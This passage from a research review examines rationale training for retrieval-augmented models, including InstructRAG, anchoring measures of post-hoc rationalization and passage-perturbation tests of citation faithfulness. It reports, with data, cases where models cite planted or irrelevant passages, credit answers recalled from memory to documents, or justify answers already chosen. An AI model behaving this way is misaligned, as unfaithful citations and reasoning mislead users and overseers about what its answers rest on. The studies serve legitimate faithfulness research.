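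Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, found something similar without any rationales. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct to answer directly and varied which documents it saw in training. Averaged over four benchmarks, the untrained model scored 34.8%. Training with documents that contained the answer, where the search had found any, raised this to 46.0%. Training with documents retrieved for some other question raised it to 45.9%. They scored by exact match, which accepts an output only if all of it matches the correct answer, so a model can gain a lot by learning to be brief. InstructRAG's metric favors longer answers. Under either metric, a model can raise its score by changing how it writes, without getting better at reading passages.

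Ding and colleagues also found that the choice of training method matters less for stronger models. On TriviaQA, the best of four ways of choosing training documents beat the worst by 14.7% in relative terms with Llama-2-7B, and by 4.4% with Llama-3-8B. They did not test training on rationales, so this only suggests that InstructRAG's advantage might also shrink on stronger models.

InstructRAG's scores fell by only 1.0 point on PopQA and 1.2 on ASQA when the model that writes its rationales was not given the correct answer. That model then has to find the answer itself, and it presumably gets many of the training questions wrong. The method's success therefore doesn't depend on having the right answer in every rationale.

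The template is a fixed sentence in which a program fills in the numbers of the documents that contain the answer string. It ends "Based on my knowledge and the provided contents, the answer is", followed by the answer. On PopQA, the template did worse than plain answers. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the string matching, which picks out documents that contain the right words by accident. The template also states no facts from the documents, and merely pointing to documents does not seem to help on PopQA. The ASQA results fit this explanation less well, because the template did better there than rationales written without passages and about as well as those written without the answer.

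Some other results suggest that the form of the examples matters a lot. In the prompting version, two examples written by the 70-billion-parameter model raised the smaller model's ASQA score from 44.7% to 47.9%, about what the larger model scored with prompted rationales. Two examples can't teach a model much about the subjects of 948 test questions, so they more likely change how it writes, for instance by getting it to cover more of the possible answers. Similarly, on PopQA, examples from ASQA worked better than PopQA's own, and Wei and colleagues suspect this is because ASQA's answers are longer.

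Training on PopQA rationales even helped a little with programming. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the trained model solved three more than the original without retrieved documents and eight more with them. Wei and colleagues attribute this to the trained model's tendency to write more comments explaining the code.

### When rationales lower accuracy

If explaining an answer first generally helped a model, training on rationales should help with most tasks. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this without retrieval on 18 datasets, ranging from school mathematics to sentiment analysis. For each dataset, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write rationales for 20,000 questions and kept only those that reached the correct answer. They then fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B on the rationales and answers, and another on the answers alone. Each model answered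 every test question ten times, and its most frequent answer counted. Because each attempt yields a single answer, writing more gives a model no scoring advantage.

Accuracy rose by more than 40 points on all four mathematics datasets and also rose on two sets of science exam questions, but it fell on 11 of the 18 datasets. On one that asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, it fell by 9.2 points, and still fell by 4.7 after a search for better training settings. Yet GPT-4o rated all but one of the 360 rationales that Zhu and colleagues had it check as helpful for reaching the answer.

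Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to difficulty, with rationales helping where a problem needs several steps and getting in the way where a model can recognise the answer at once. InstructRAG's results don't fit this explanation well. Its largest gain over plain fine-tuning was on Natural Questions, where most answers are single facts, and its smallest was on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where questions need several steps. The GPT-4o judge's results show that the scoring explains part of this. Sorting useful passages from useless ones may also count as a step that Zhu and colleagues' simpler tasks lack.

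To find out why accuracy fell, they replaced the rationales in three datasets with meaningless placeholder tokens of equal length. Accuracy returned to the level reached by training on answers alone, so the harm came from the rationales' content, not their length. They also examined 100 questions that the model trained on answers got right and the model trained on rationales got wrong. The rationale was illogical in 57 cases, missed the point of the question in 18, and mostly repeated the question in 23. The answer contradicted the rationale in only two.

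This is some evidence that the written reasoning influences the answer. If the model had already chosen its answer before writing the rationale, bad rationales should not have made it miss questions it could otherwise answer. But the evidence is indirect, because training on different text also changes the weights in other ways, and an early misunderstanding could produce both the faulty rationale and the wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues also cut a rationale off at successive points and sampled 100 answers at each one. The probability of the correct answer fluctuated for most of the text and then jumped at a single point, although they had expected it to rise step by step.

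Rationales often made the models' confidence more accurate as well. Zhu and colleagues took the share of the ten attempts that agreed as the model's confidence. They sorted the predictions into bins by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, known as the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |Acc(B_m) − Conf(B_m)|

Here B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, N is the total number of predictions, and Acc and Conf are the bin's average accuracy and confidence. A model that is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident has no calibration error. Training with rationales reduced this error on 12 of the 18 datasets compared with training on answers alone. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 0.58 to 0.04. Changes in calibration were closely correlated with changes in accuracy (0.97). Good calibration helps someone decide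 whether to trust an answer, but it doesn't show that the answer came from the retrieved passages, because a model can also be well calibrated about things it remembers.

### Answers that no passage contained

For InstructRAG's benchmarks, Wei and colleagues also report how often at least one retrieved passage contains the correct answer string. Let A be the share of questions scored as correct and R the share for which some passage contains the string. Even if the model correctly answers every question for which a passage contains the string, it must also correctly answer at least A − R of all questions without the string in any passage.

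On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the passages contain the answer for 40.7% of questions, but the model fine-tuned on rationales scores 57.2%. So for at least 16.5% of questions (about 2,075 of 12,576), the scoring program marked the output correct although the answer string was in none of the ten passages. These make up more than a quarter of the model's correct answers. The true share is probably higher, because the model must have missed some questions whose answers were in the passages. On TriviaQA, the same subtraction gives 5.0% (78.5 minus 73.5). On PopQA and Natural Questions, accuracy is lower than the share of questions whose passages contain the answer, so the subtraction gives no useful lower bound.

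It would be a mistake to read the 16.5% as the share of questions answered from memory, for three reasons:

- **Multi-step inference.** A question might ask whether two directors have the same nationality. If one passage calls the first director American and another calls the second American, the passages establish that the answer is "yes" without containing the word.
- **Answers named in the question.** Asked which of two films came out first, a model can guess and be right half the time. A rationale that discusses both films will contain the correct title whichever one it chooses, and will score as correct.
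- **String matching.** A passage may give the answer in another form, such as "USA" where the dataset has "United States". The count of passages that contain the answer then comes out too low.

The scores without passages show that memory and guessing could still account for much of the accuracy. Without any passages, the untrained model scored 45.6% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and adding passages lowered its score to 43.4%. The 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 scored 57.5% without passages, slightly more than the smaller model scored with passages and training. Wei and colleagues suspect that Llama-3 had seen some of the benchmark questions in its original training.

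On PopQA, by contrast, the untrained model's accuracy rose from 22.8% to 62.3% when it received passages, so the passages must have turned at least 39.5% of the questions from wrong to right. This is about the best evidence benchmark scores can give that passages caused answers. But the comparison covers only the untrained model, since Wei and colleagues don't report the fine-tuned model's PopQA score without passages. It also shows only that correct answers often depended on the passages, not which ones did.

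### Citations and support

Models can cite a document for each statement in their ASQA answers, which allows a separate test of support. Citation precision is roughly the share of citations that support the statement they accompany, and citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. A natural language inference classifier judges support for both measures. All the results below use Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

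| Method | Correct answers | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages only | 40.0 | 62.1 | 66.4 |
| Self-RAG | 36.9 | 69.7 | 69.7 |
| InstructRAG, examples in the prompt | 44.7 | 70.9 | 74.1 |
| InstructRAG, fine-tuned | 47.6 | 65.7 | 70.5 |

Both versions of InstructRAG cite better than the untrained model given only the passages. The fine-tuned version gives the most correct answers, but its citation precision is 5.2 points below the prompted version's and 4.0 below Self-RAG's. Wei and colleagues say they designed the method to improve answers, not citations. Using a larger model has a similar effect. With prompted rationales, the 70-billion-parameter model found more of the correct answers than the 8-billion-parameter one (47.8% against 44.7%), but its citation precision was lower (69.1% against 70.9%). These scores show that a model can answer more questions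 correctly while supporting its statements less well. The larger model may be attaching citations to facts it learned in training, but the scores aren't enough to confirm that.

The self-reasoning method of Xia and colleagues, which trains Llama 2 on text by GPT-4, shows the two measures diverging the other way. They included an unusually good control, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on the same samples with the reasoning text removed. Adding the reasoning text had these effects:

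| Measure | Without reasoning text | With reasoning text |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, accuracy | 36.8 | 38.0 |
| PopQA, accuracy | 54.4 | 54.2 |
| FEVER, accuracy | 67.5 | 78.6 |
| ASQA, correct answers | 28.5 | 33.9 |
| ASQA, citation precision | 47.2 | 66.3 |
| ASQA, citation recall | 45.4 | 70.8 |

The reasoning text made almost no difference to accuracy on the two benchmarks of short factual questions. The large gain was on FEVER, where the model has to decide whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Much of this task is judging the documents, and Xia and colleagues' model answers that there is not enough information if it judges none of them relevant. Removing the relevance judgements from the 13-billion-parameter version lowered its accuracy on FEVER from 83.9% to 72.2%.

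The biggest improvements were in citations. This may be partly because Xia and colleagues selected training samples with the same kind of automatic citation check they later used for scoring. However, human annotators ranked the methods in much the same order, so the improvement in support appears to be real. The 13-billion-parameter version even had higher citation recall than GPT-4 (72.3% against 68.5%), which had written its training text.

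Xia and colleagues also pasted the finished model's reasoning into the prompts of ordinary Llama 2 and Vicuna models and had them answer again. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 32.7% to 38.3% on Natural Questions and from 53.4% to 79.2% on FEVER. The reasoning evidently contains information that helps another model reach the right answer. This is relevant to what Jia and colleagues call sufficiency, but it doesn't show whether the model that wrote the reasoning depended on it.

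Benchmarks of this kind measure accuracy and, where they score citations, support. Neither measures faithfulness, and unfaithful behaviour can even raise accuracy. Wei, Zhou and colleagues describe their method as keeping a model's reasoning in line with the retrieved evidence. Yet they count it as a strength that the method still does well when no passage contains the answer, partly by drawing on what the model learned in training. That is a strength for a user who just wants the right answer. But if the model recalls an answer from training and credits it to a passage that happens to agree, as in the Berlin example, neither score falls.

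## What changes when the answer is visible to the writer

Benchmark scores reveal little about how a rationale came about, but researchers can also examine the training text itself. In InstructRAG, the model that writes the training rationales sees the correct answer, and the model that learns from them does not. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, describe this as a mismatch between two probability distributions. With Q for the question, A for the answer and R for the written reasoning, the training texts are draws from

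P(R | Q, A),

while the trained model has to write from

P(R | Q).

Seeing the answer can change the rationale someone writes. A writer who knows that Tower Bridge crosses the Thames can go straight to document 2, while one who doesn't might start with the Sacramento River, notice that document 1 is about the wrong bridge, and then reconsider. If the training texts never show this kind of correction, the model has no examples of how to do it. Peng and colleagues expect such a model to learn a "linear, confident, and non-exploratory" style that fails when it doesn't already know the answer.

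### Three measures of dependence on the answer

Peng and colleagues propose three scores for how strongly a text depends on the answer its writer saw. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that turn up in the reasoning:

A_lex = Σ_w idf(w) · min(tf_R(w), tf_A(w)) / Σ_w idf(w) · tf_A(w)

The sums run over the answer's content words, leaving out those already in the question. Here tf_R(w) and tf_A(w) are how often the word w occurs in the reasoning and in the answer, and idf(w) is a weight that is larger for rarer words. For example, if the answer is "the Thames at Southwark", with invented weights of 3 for "Thames" and 5 for "Southwark", reasoning that mentions only the Thames scores 3/8, or 0.375.

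Trajectory anchoring is the amount by which seeing the answer lowers a model's uncertainty about the next token:

A_traj = (1/|R|) Σ_t [H(r_t | Q, R_<t) − H(r_t | Q, A, R_<t)]

|R| is the length of the reasoning in tokens, R_<t is the text before position t, and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Suppose that at some position four continuations look equally likely when the answer is hidden, but only two when it is visible. Entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, a gap of 1 bit, and the score is the average of these gaps. To save computation, Peng and colleagues measured the gap at five points in each text.

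Probabilistic anchoring runs the other way, from the reasoning to the answer. Let ℓ(A | C) be the average log-probability, in bits per token, that a model gives the answer in context C. The negative of this is the answer's surprisal. The score is the fraction of the surprisal that the reasoning removes, with negative results set to zero:

A_prob = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / [−ℓ(A | Q)]

If the answer's average base-2 log-probability per token is −4 given only the question and −1 with the reasoning added, the score is (−1 + 4) / 4 = 0.75. The probability of a typical answer token has risen from 1 in 16 to 1 in 2.

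### Hiding the answer, or planning first

For their main measurements, Peng and colleagues took 10,000 user queries from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and had the large model Qwen3-Max write and refine an answer to each. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, then received the query with its answer and wrote the reasoning. They compared four prompts and scored 5,000 texts from each:

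- The neutral prompt asked for an explanation of how to get from the question to the answer.
- The suppression prompt added an order not to reveal the answer or hint at it, stated three times.
- A stronger version added that the model would be "severely punished by the Almighty Ruler" for any leak.
- The skeleton prompt had the model write an abstract plan before the reasoning.

Each step of a skeleton has one of eight labels, such as planning, retrieval, inference or evaluation, and a short description that leaves out results, so "calculate the ratio" is acceptable but "calculate 0.5" is not. For the Tower Bridge question, the steps might be to retrieve what each document says about a bridge of that name, evaluate which bridge the question means, and infer the river. The model, which can see the answer throughout, then writes its reasoning with the skeleton as a guide.

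| Prompt | Lexical anchoring (rescaled) | Trajectory anchoring (rescaled) | Probabilistic anchoring (rescaled) | Share of the answer's surprisal removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 5.8% |
| Suppression | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 5.6% |
| Stronger suppression | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 5.5% |
| Skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 4.6% |

On the rescaled scores, zero is the average for reasoning that the model wrote without seeing the answer, and 50 is roughly the median of the four prompts, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that half of anything depends on the answer. The last column gives the unscaled version of probabilistic anchoring. Even the neutral texts reduced surprisal by only 5.8%, compared with 75% in the invented example, probably because the answers were long chatbot responses whose exact wording is hard to predict. Reasoning written without the answer reduced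 it by about 0.3%.

Peng and colleagues also sort the texts into four groups by trajectory and probabilistic anchoring, and call those that score below 50 on both measures "authentic reasoning". With the skeleton prompt, 54.8% of texts fell in this group, compared with 38.0% with the neutral prompt. Because the cut-off comes from the median of the prompts under comparison, the label means that a text depends less on the answer than usual.

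Telling the model to hide the answer cut word overlap by only 3% to 4%, and trajectory anchoring rose by about 11%. Peng and colleagues hypothesize that the model, like a person trying not to think of a white bear, has to keep track of the answer to avoid mentioning it, which gives the answer more influence over each word. This hypothesis predicts, for example, that a model told to hide the answer should pay more attention to it while writing, but they leave that test to future work.

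A simpler explanation is possible. Once a text names the Thames, a model reading it can get the answer from the text, so supplying the answer separately makes little difference. If the text withholds the name, supplying the answer makes a difference for longer. Suppression could therefore raise trajectory anchoring even if the model writing the text did no extra monitoring.

The effect is also fragile. When Peng and colleagues repeated the analysis with Qwen3-8B, stronger suppression raised trajectory anchoring by only 1.6%. The lexical scores matched the first model's to the decimal, which suggests that the researchers rescored the same texts. An earlier version of their work used a different middle measure, based on how uncertainty varies along a text. They dropped it because it tracked text length and because its rise under suppression mostly disappeared when they recalculated it against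 reasoning written without the answer.

The skeleton's advantage holds up better, with lower scores on all three measures for both models. Peng and colleagues suggest that a plan gives the model something to follow besides the answer. They also prove a limit on how much of the answer the skeleton S can carry. For a skeleton of n steps,

I(A; S | Q) ≤ n log₂ 8 + Σ_i ε_i,

where I is mutual information, the 8 is the number of labels, and ε_i is whatever the description of step i gives away. Each label carries at most 3 bits, so the labels of a ten-step skeleton carry at most 30. That is little compared with a long chatbot response, but enough in principle to pick out one answer from a billion, so the limit guarantees nothing for an answer like "Thames".

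It also covers only the skeleton. The model still sees the answer while it writes the reasoning, and nothing limits the answer's influence at that stage. Peng and colleagues did not try hiding the answer there, but they did swap it for a different one and have the model write again. On a scale from 0 to 1, the content words changed by 0.86 with a skeleton and 0.90 without one, so the reasoning written with a skeleton still depended heavily on which answer the model saw.

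### What the mismatch costs

Peng and colleagues then fine-tuned several models on 100,000 texts of each kind, this time written by a model with 235 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B's results are typical. For the last row, the large model was first trained to write skeletons and reasoning in the right format.

| Training text | ArenaHard (open-ended questions) | MultiChallenge (long conversations) | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) |
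|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50.8 | 38.2 | 33.3 |
| Stronger suppression | 52.8 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton first | 56.3 | 39.4 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton first, by a trained writer | 59.5 | 41.2 | 44.2 |

Qwen3-8B scored 70.0 on AIME before this training. Peng and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to reasoning written with the answer in view, but they also note that the training data contained little comparable mathematics. These runs had no group trained on reasoning written without the answer, which would have separated the two causes. A smaller comparison on 16,000 queries did include such a group. It was trained on ordinary reasoning by Qwen3-Max and scored 45.2 on ArenaHard, while the group trained on the neutral answer-visible texts scored 44.0.

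*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of showing the model the answer. Qwen3-8B wrote two solutions to each of 935 mathematics problems, one from the problem alone and one after being given the answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. Lee and colleagues kept only solutions with correct final answers and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the copy trained on solutions written without the answer scored 95.1%, and the other copy scored 78.9%. On AIME problems the gap was 27 points. Shortening the solutions written without the answer to match the length of the others made almost no difference.

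Most of the loss came from asking the model to reason towards a known answer, rather than from including the answer in the prompt. When Lee and colleagues kept the answer in the prompt but told the model to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end, the loss shrank from 16.2 points to 4.3. With two more neutral instructions, the loss was 1.3 and 0.7 points. InstructRAG's prompt, which asks how the documents "lead to the answer", resembles the harmful instruction more than the neutral ones.

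Surprisingly, much of the damage came from single lines. Lee and colleagues took the 438 texts that stated the answer within the first fifth of the reasoning and deleted the line where it first appeared. Training on the edited texts raised the score from 64.2% to 88.8%. A filter that checks only final answers would have passed both versions. *HEAL* (2026) presents a more elaborate filter for reasoning written with the answer in view, though it notes that plausible but invalid rationalizations may still get through.

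The effect also depends on how much the writer sees. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model complete solutions, including the reasoning behind them. The texts it then wrote averaged about 1,900 tokens, down from 13,000 when it wrote unaided, and words such as "wait" and "perhaps" fell from 183 per text to 9. Fine-tuning the model on 800 of these texts, all correct, lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 54.8% to 20.2%, compared with 51.0% after fine-tuning on texts it had written unaided. But when the model saw only the final write-up of each solution, its texts were nearly as long and as hesitant as its unaided ones. A one-word answer to a factual question may change the writing even less, although a bare answer was enough to do harm in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

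### With passages in the input

None of these experiments used retrieved passages, and no study appears to have applied the three anchoring measures to rationales over passages. With a set of documents D, the comparison would be between P(R | Q, D, A) and P(R | Q, D). Both are conditioned on the documents, which should often make the mismatch smaller. Document 2 already names the Thames, so telling the writer that the answer is "Thames" adds little. The mismatch should be largest when the search fails to find the answer, because the writer is still given it but the trained model would have to recall it unaided.

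Two of the measures, lexical and probabilistic anchoring, would need changes. Lexical anchoring would be at its maximum because any good rationale about Tower Bridge contains the word "Thames". Probabilistic anchoring would be close to its maximum because a reader of the rationale would almost certainly guess the answer. Cutting off the last sentence wouldn't solve this, because an honest summary of document 2 also names the river.

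A high probabilistic anchoring score doesn't show that the writer started from the conclusion, because a valid proof also makes its conclusion predictable. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that valid reasoning should raise the score somewhat, so they use reasoning written without the answer as a baseline. Work on scoring explanations has faced a related problem. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, count only the information that an explanation adds beyond the question and the answer. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found that existing scores fail on explanations that give the answer away, and designed one that discounts clues a small model could exploit. Either approach would distinguish "the answer is the Thames" from a sentence about what document 2 states, but neither could show whether the writer had read document 2 before settling on the answer.

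Trajectory anchoring would be easier to adapt. Both contexts would include the documents, and rationales written without the answer would serve as the baseline. Wei and colleagues have already produced rationales with and without the answer visible for their ablation.

Limited evidence suggests that showing the writer the answer doesn't cause the large accuracy losses in RAG that it causes in mathematics. In InstructRAG's ablation, hiding the answer from the writer slightly lowered the trained model's scores. Lee and colleagues also found no loss on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. They attribute this to the tests requiring little derivation. The same is true of many questions in RAG benchmarks.

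Measuring accuracy alone could still miss a change in how a model treats its documents. In *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer questions about scientific papers. They then altered one fact in each test paper so that it supported a different answer, and measured how often the model kept its old answer when it had answered correctly from the original paper. The rate was 20.1% before training, 23.7% after training on plain answers and 29.6% after training on a larger model's reasoning, filtered for correct answers. Accuracy on the original papers rose at the same time, from 49.0% to 51.4%.

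The larger model apparently wrote this reasoning without seeing the answers, so training on reasoning can make a model less responsive to its documents even without that kind of mismatch. In a second method, the student wrote its own reasoning and the larger model supplied a target for each token. The rate of old answers rose to 35.8%, but was only 14.8% when the larger model could also see the exact passage that settled the question. That passage will usually contain the answer, so knowing the answer may do less harm when the larger model also sees where it appears in the document.

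### Whether the trained model reasons backwards

InstructRAG's training rationales are, by design, written by a model that already has the answer and finds reasons for it. It doesn't follow that a model trained on them also settles on an answer before finding reasons. The trained model never sees the answer, and it can learn only the writer's wording, not its procedure. To write "Document 2 is useful", it has to pick out document 2, and comparing the documents is a good way to do that. Training on these rationales might therefore teach the model to search the documents before settling on an answer.

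A model that writes a rationale over retrieved passages may have found the answer before it writes its first word, since judging a document useful involves seeing that it answers the question. A model that decides early may therefore still have read the answer in the passages.

Lee and colleagues provide some evidence that a model trained on the writer's text picks up the writer's habits. On new problems, with no answer in view, the model trained on answer-visible text stated its final answer within the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the model trained on the other texts and 38.7% for the original model. The gap persisted on problems that all three solved, but it shrank from 9.4 points to between 2.3 and 4.4 when Lee and colleagues measured the answer's position in characters from the start instead of as a fraction of the text. The answer's position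 is also only a feature of the wording, since a model can state a guess early and then test it properly.

A model can also justify answers it has already chosen without having been trained on rationales written from a known answer. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) reports that written reasoning often plays this role in instruction-tuned models, the type that InstructRAG starts from. It found that models trained on the reasoning of stronger models, by contrast, depended heavily on their written steps and often changed their answers after writing them. If InstructRAG's model does justify answers it has already chosen, it may have done so before it was given any rationales.

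A direct test would be to train one RAG model on rationales written with the answer visible and another on rationales written without it, then compare how much each relies on the retrieved passages. Wei and colleagues trained both models but compared only their scores.

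## Experiments that alter the retrieved passages

Researchers test how much a model relies on its passages by altering them, asking the question again and comparing the two outputs. If the answer changes, the altered text affected it. If only the citation changes, the experiment shows how the model chooses a source to cite, but the model may have gotten the answer elsewhere.

### Planting an answer's words in another passage

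Wallat and colleagues studied Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each. The model first predicts which passages are relevant and which it will cite, then writes an answer without citations, and finally writes the answer again with citations. It therefore adds citations after it has written an answer, although it can see the passages throughout. It cited every passage it had predicted it would cite in only 820 of 1,430 answers.

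The researchers then took a statement that the model had cited and added it to a different passage. For example, when they asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, the model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. They added the name to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, where it interrupted a quotation from the speech. The model gave the same answer, but this time cited the Nixon passage along with the other two.

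| Where they planted the statement | Answers that repeated the statement | Of these, answers that cited the altered passage for it |
|---|---|---|
| A random passage, retrieved for some other question | 936 of 1,344 | 116 (12%) |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 of 702 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for a different statement | 525 of 829 | 290 (55%) |

Wallat and colleagues left out the answers that didn't repeat the statement, because those have no citation to compare. Counting them as cases where planting had no effect would lower the three rates to 9%, 39% and 35%.

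The paper's summary, that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, is easy to misread. The figure is the share of passages containing a planted phrase that Command R+ cited, in a test designed to provoke such citations. It doesn't estimate how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful. By the paper's count, the model also cites about three of its five passages for an average statement, so the planted phrase made an uncited passage about as likely to be cited as any other.

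Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the altered passages might contain the answer. The model produced the original statement in 14% to 21% of cases when it received only the altered passage, and in 30% to 43% when it received passages it had originally cited. They had expected a rate near zero for the altered passages and a much higher one for the originally cited passages. When given only the altered passage, the model may have recalled the answer from memory or taken the planted phrase as a hint. If it took the hint, the altered passage did influence the answer, and citing that passage was less arbitrary than assumed in the test.

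### Four words about Heath Ledger

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026) with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. In one example, they asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered that Heath Ledger does and cited passage 1, an article about Ledger that mentions the role. Passage 4, a plot summary of the Batman cartoon "Christmas with the Joker", mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. They then appended four words of the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to passage 4 and asked again. The model gave the same answer but now cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the input.

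For the control, they ran the model on the same passages without the planted words and subtracted one rate from the other:

effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

Their main test plants the words in a passage that the model had retrieved but not cited, such as the cartoon summary. The second term is zero by design here, because removing the four words restores the original input and the model, which always picks its most probable next token, writes its original answer again. For random passages they had to measure the control, and the model cited an unaltered random passage in only 5 of 1,987 cases.

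The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan chose these passages because the model cited them, so without any planting, 100% of answers cited them. With planting, 79% to 90% of the new answers cited such a passage somewhere, which is therefore not evidence of post-rationalization. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence whose words they had planted, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues also matched citations to statements, so citations attached to other sentences don't inflate their 55%.

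In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B followed the planted words for 14.0% of claims on Natural Questions (52 of 371), 9.1% on QAMPARI, whose questions have many answers, and 14.8% on HAGRID. All three datasets draw on Wikipedia. On RAGTruth, which uses web text, the rate was 2.9%. Khan and Bhuyan describe the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, but the combined rate is 145 of 1,123, or about one in eight. They can't tell whether the lower rate on RAGTruth comes from the web text or from its longer answers.

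Part of the gap between these rates and 57% comes from the required format. Qwen2.5-7B had to end each sentence with exactly one citation, so the planted passage had to displace the real source. Command R+ could add the planted passage to its list, as it did with Nixon's speech. Khan and Bhuyan also scored every claim, whether or not the planted words reappeared, because the model repeated those words in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted them. The models and the planted phrases also differed. These differences don't fully explain the gap, because the two studies nearly agree for random passages on Natural Questions, at 12% and 10.8%.

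Planting shows that a model may choose its citation by matching words, but not that the answer came from memory. Qwen2.5-7B may well have taken Ledger's name from passage 1, written its sentence, and then picked passage 4 when it had to cite a source. In that case, a retrieved passage would have caused the answer, but the citation would point to the wrong one. The moved citation also doesn't prove that the original one was unfaithful, since the model may have used passage 1 the first time and cited it correctly.

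The planted passage is also a somewhat reasonable source to cite, since a text about the Joker that ends "Heath Ledger plays the" comes close to stating the answer. That may be why models cited relevant passages more often than random ones in both studies. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the new citation could result from the instruction to answer only from the passages, but they have not checked by hand how often this explanation fits.

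### Search agents trained on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with rewards for correct answers. These rewards did not depend on citations, so there was little reason to expect improvement. The table gives the percentage of claims for which each model cited the planted passage.

| Model | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
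|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.0 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 2.9 |
| Search-R1 | 12.8 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| ReSearch | 14.1 | 7.5 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| R-Search | 14.7 | 12.2 | 18.6 | 5.9 |

No agent was detectably better than the model it came from. R-Search was worse on all four datasets, but only the 3.0-point difference on RAGTruth was statistically significant. The samples gave an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 7 points. This rules out a large improvement, but 7 points is half the original model's rate on Natural Questions, so the test could have missed a reduction of, say, a quarter.

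The agents had been trained to run their own searches, but in this experiment they received five fixed passages and an unfamiliar citation format. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, against 37% for the original model, so the two models' rates cover somewhat different questions. The experiment doesn't include a model fine-tuned on rationales, such as InstructRAG.

Citations can also change when nobody adds misleading text. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, saved 113 search sessions by an agent running on GPT-5.4, each with two retrieved documents that supported the same fact. They rewrote one document either as continuous prose or with headings and lists, left the rest of the session unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again. The structured version received 0.50 more citations per answer than the prose version. In one pair, both documents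 said that a passport must be valid for six months. The rewritten one received no citations as prose and three or four when structured, while the other was cited every time. The facts were meant to be the same in both versions, so the number of citations a document receives is a poor measure of how much information the model took from it.

Selvam and Ghosh also reran some of the unchanged sessions. In 15% of cases, the model cited the document in one run but not the other, just because of randomness in text generation. Any experiment that alters a passage and looks for a changed citation has to allow for this randomness. Khan and Bhuyan avoided the problem by removing it from generation.

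### Changing a fact throughout the passages

In their value-swapping test, Abbas and colleagues check the model's answer instead of its citation. For example, if the retrieved passages say Tower Bridge opened in 1894, the researchers change the year to 1921 throughout. They then count an answer of 1921 as coming from the passages and an answer of 1894 as coming from memory. If the model gives neither year, they leave the case undecided, which happened for 19% to 24% of the records. They exclude any question that contains the value, since they can't edit the question.

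The experiment used 800 questions from ASQA, with five passages each. The last two columns of the table show how often a sentence had a citation, grouped by where the test located the sentence's source.

| Model | Answers from memory | Memory-based answers with a citation | Passage-based answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% (6 of 498) | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% (27 of 417) | 44% | 53% |
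| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% (38 of 456) | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% (35 of 426) | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% (56 of 420) | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% (70 of 446) | 94% | 98% |

Within the Qwen family, the share of claims that come from memory rises with model size, although the middle sizes hardly differ. Larger models know more, and Qwen2.5-7B relied on memory more often for claims it could also produce without any passages. By this test, 13.2% of those claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the rest. Llama-3.1-8B relied on memory about twice as often as the Qwen model of similar size, so size is not the only factor.

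The citation columns show that readers can't tell from the presence of a citation whether an answer came from the passages or the model's memory. For each of the four larger models, the citation rates for the two kinds of answer differed by no more than about five points. The two smallest models often left out citations for both kinds, apparently because they had trouble with the format.

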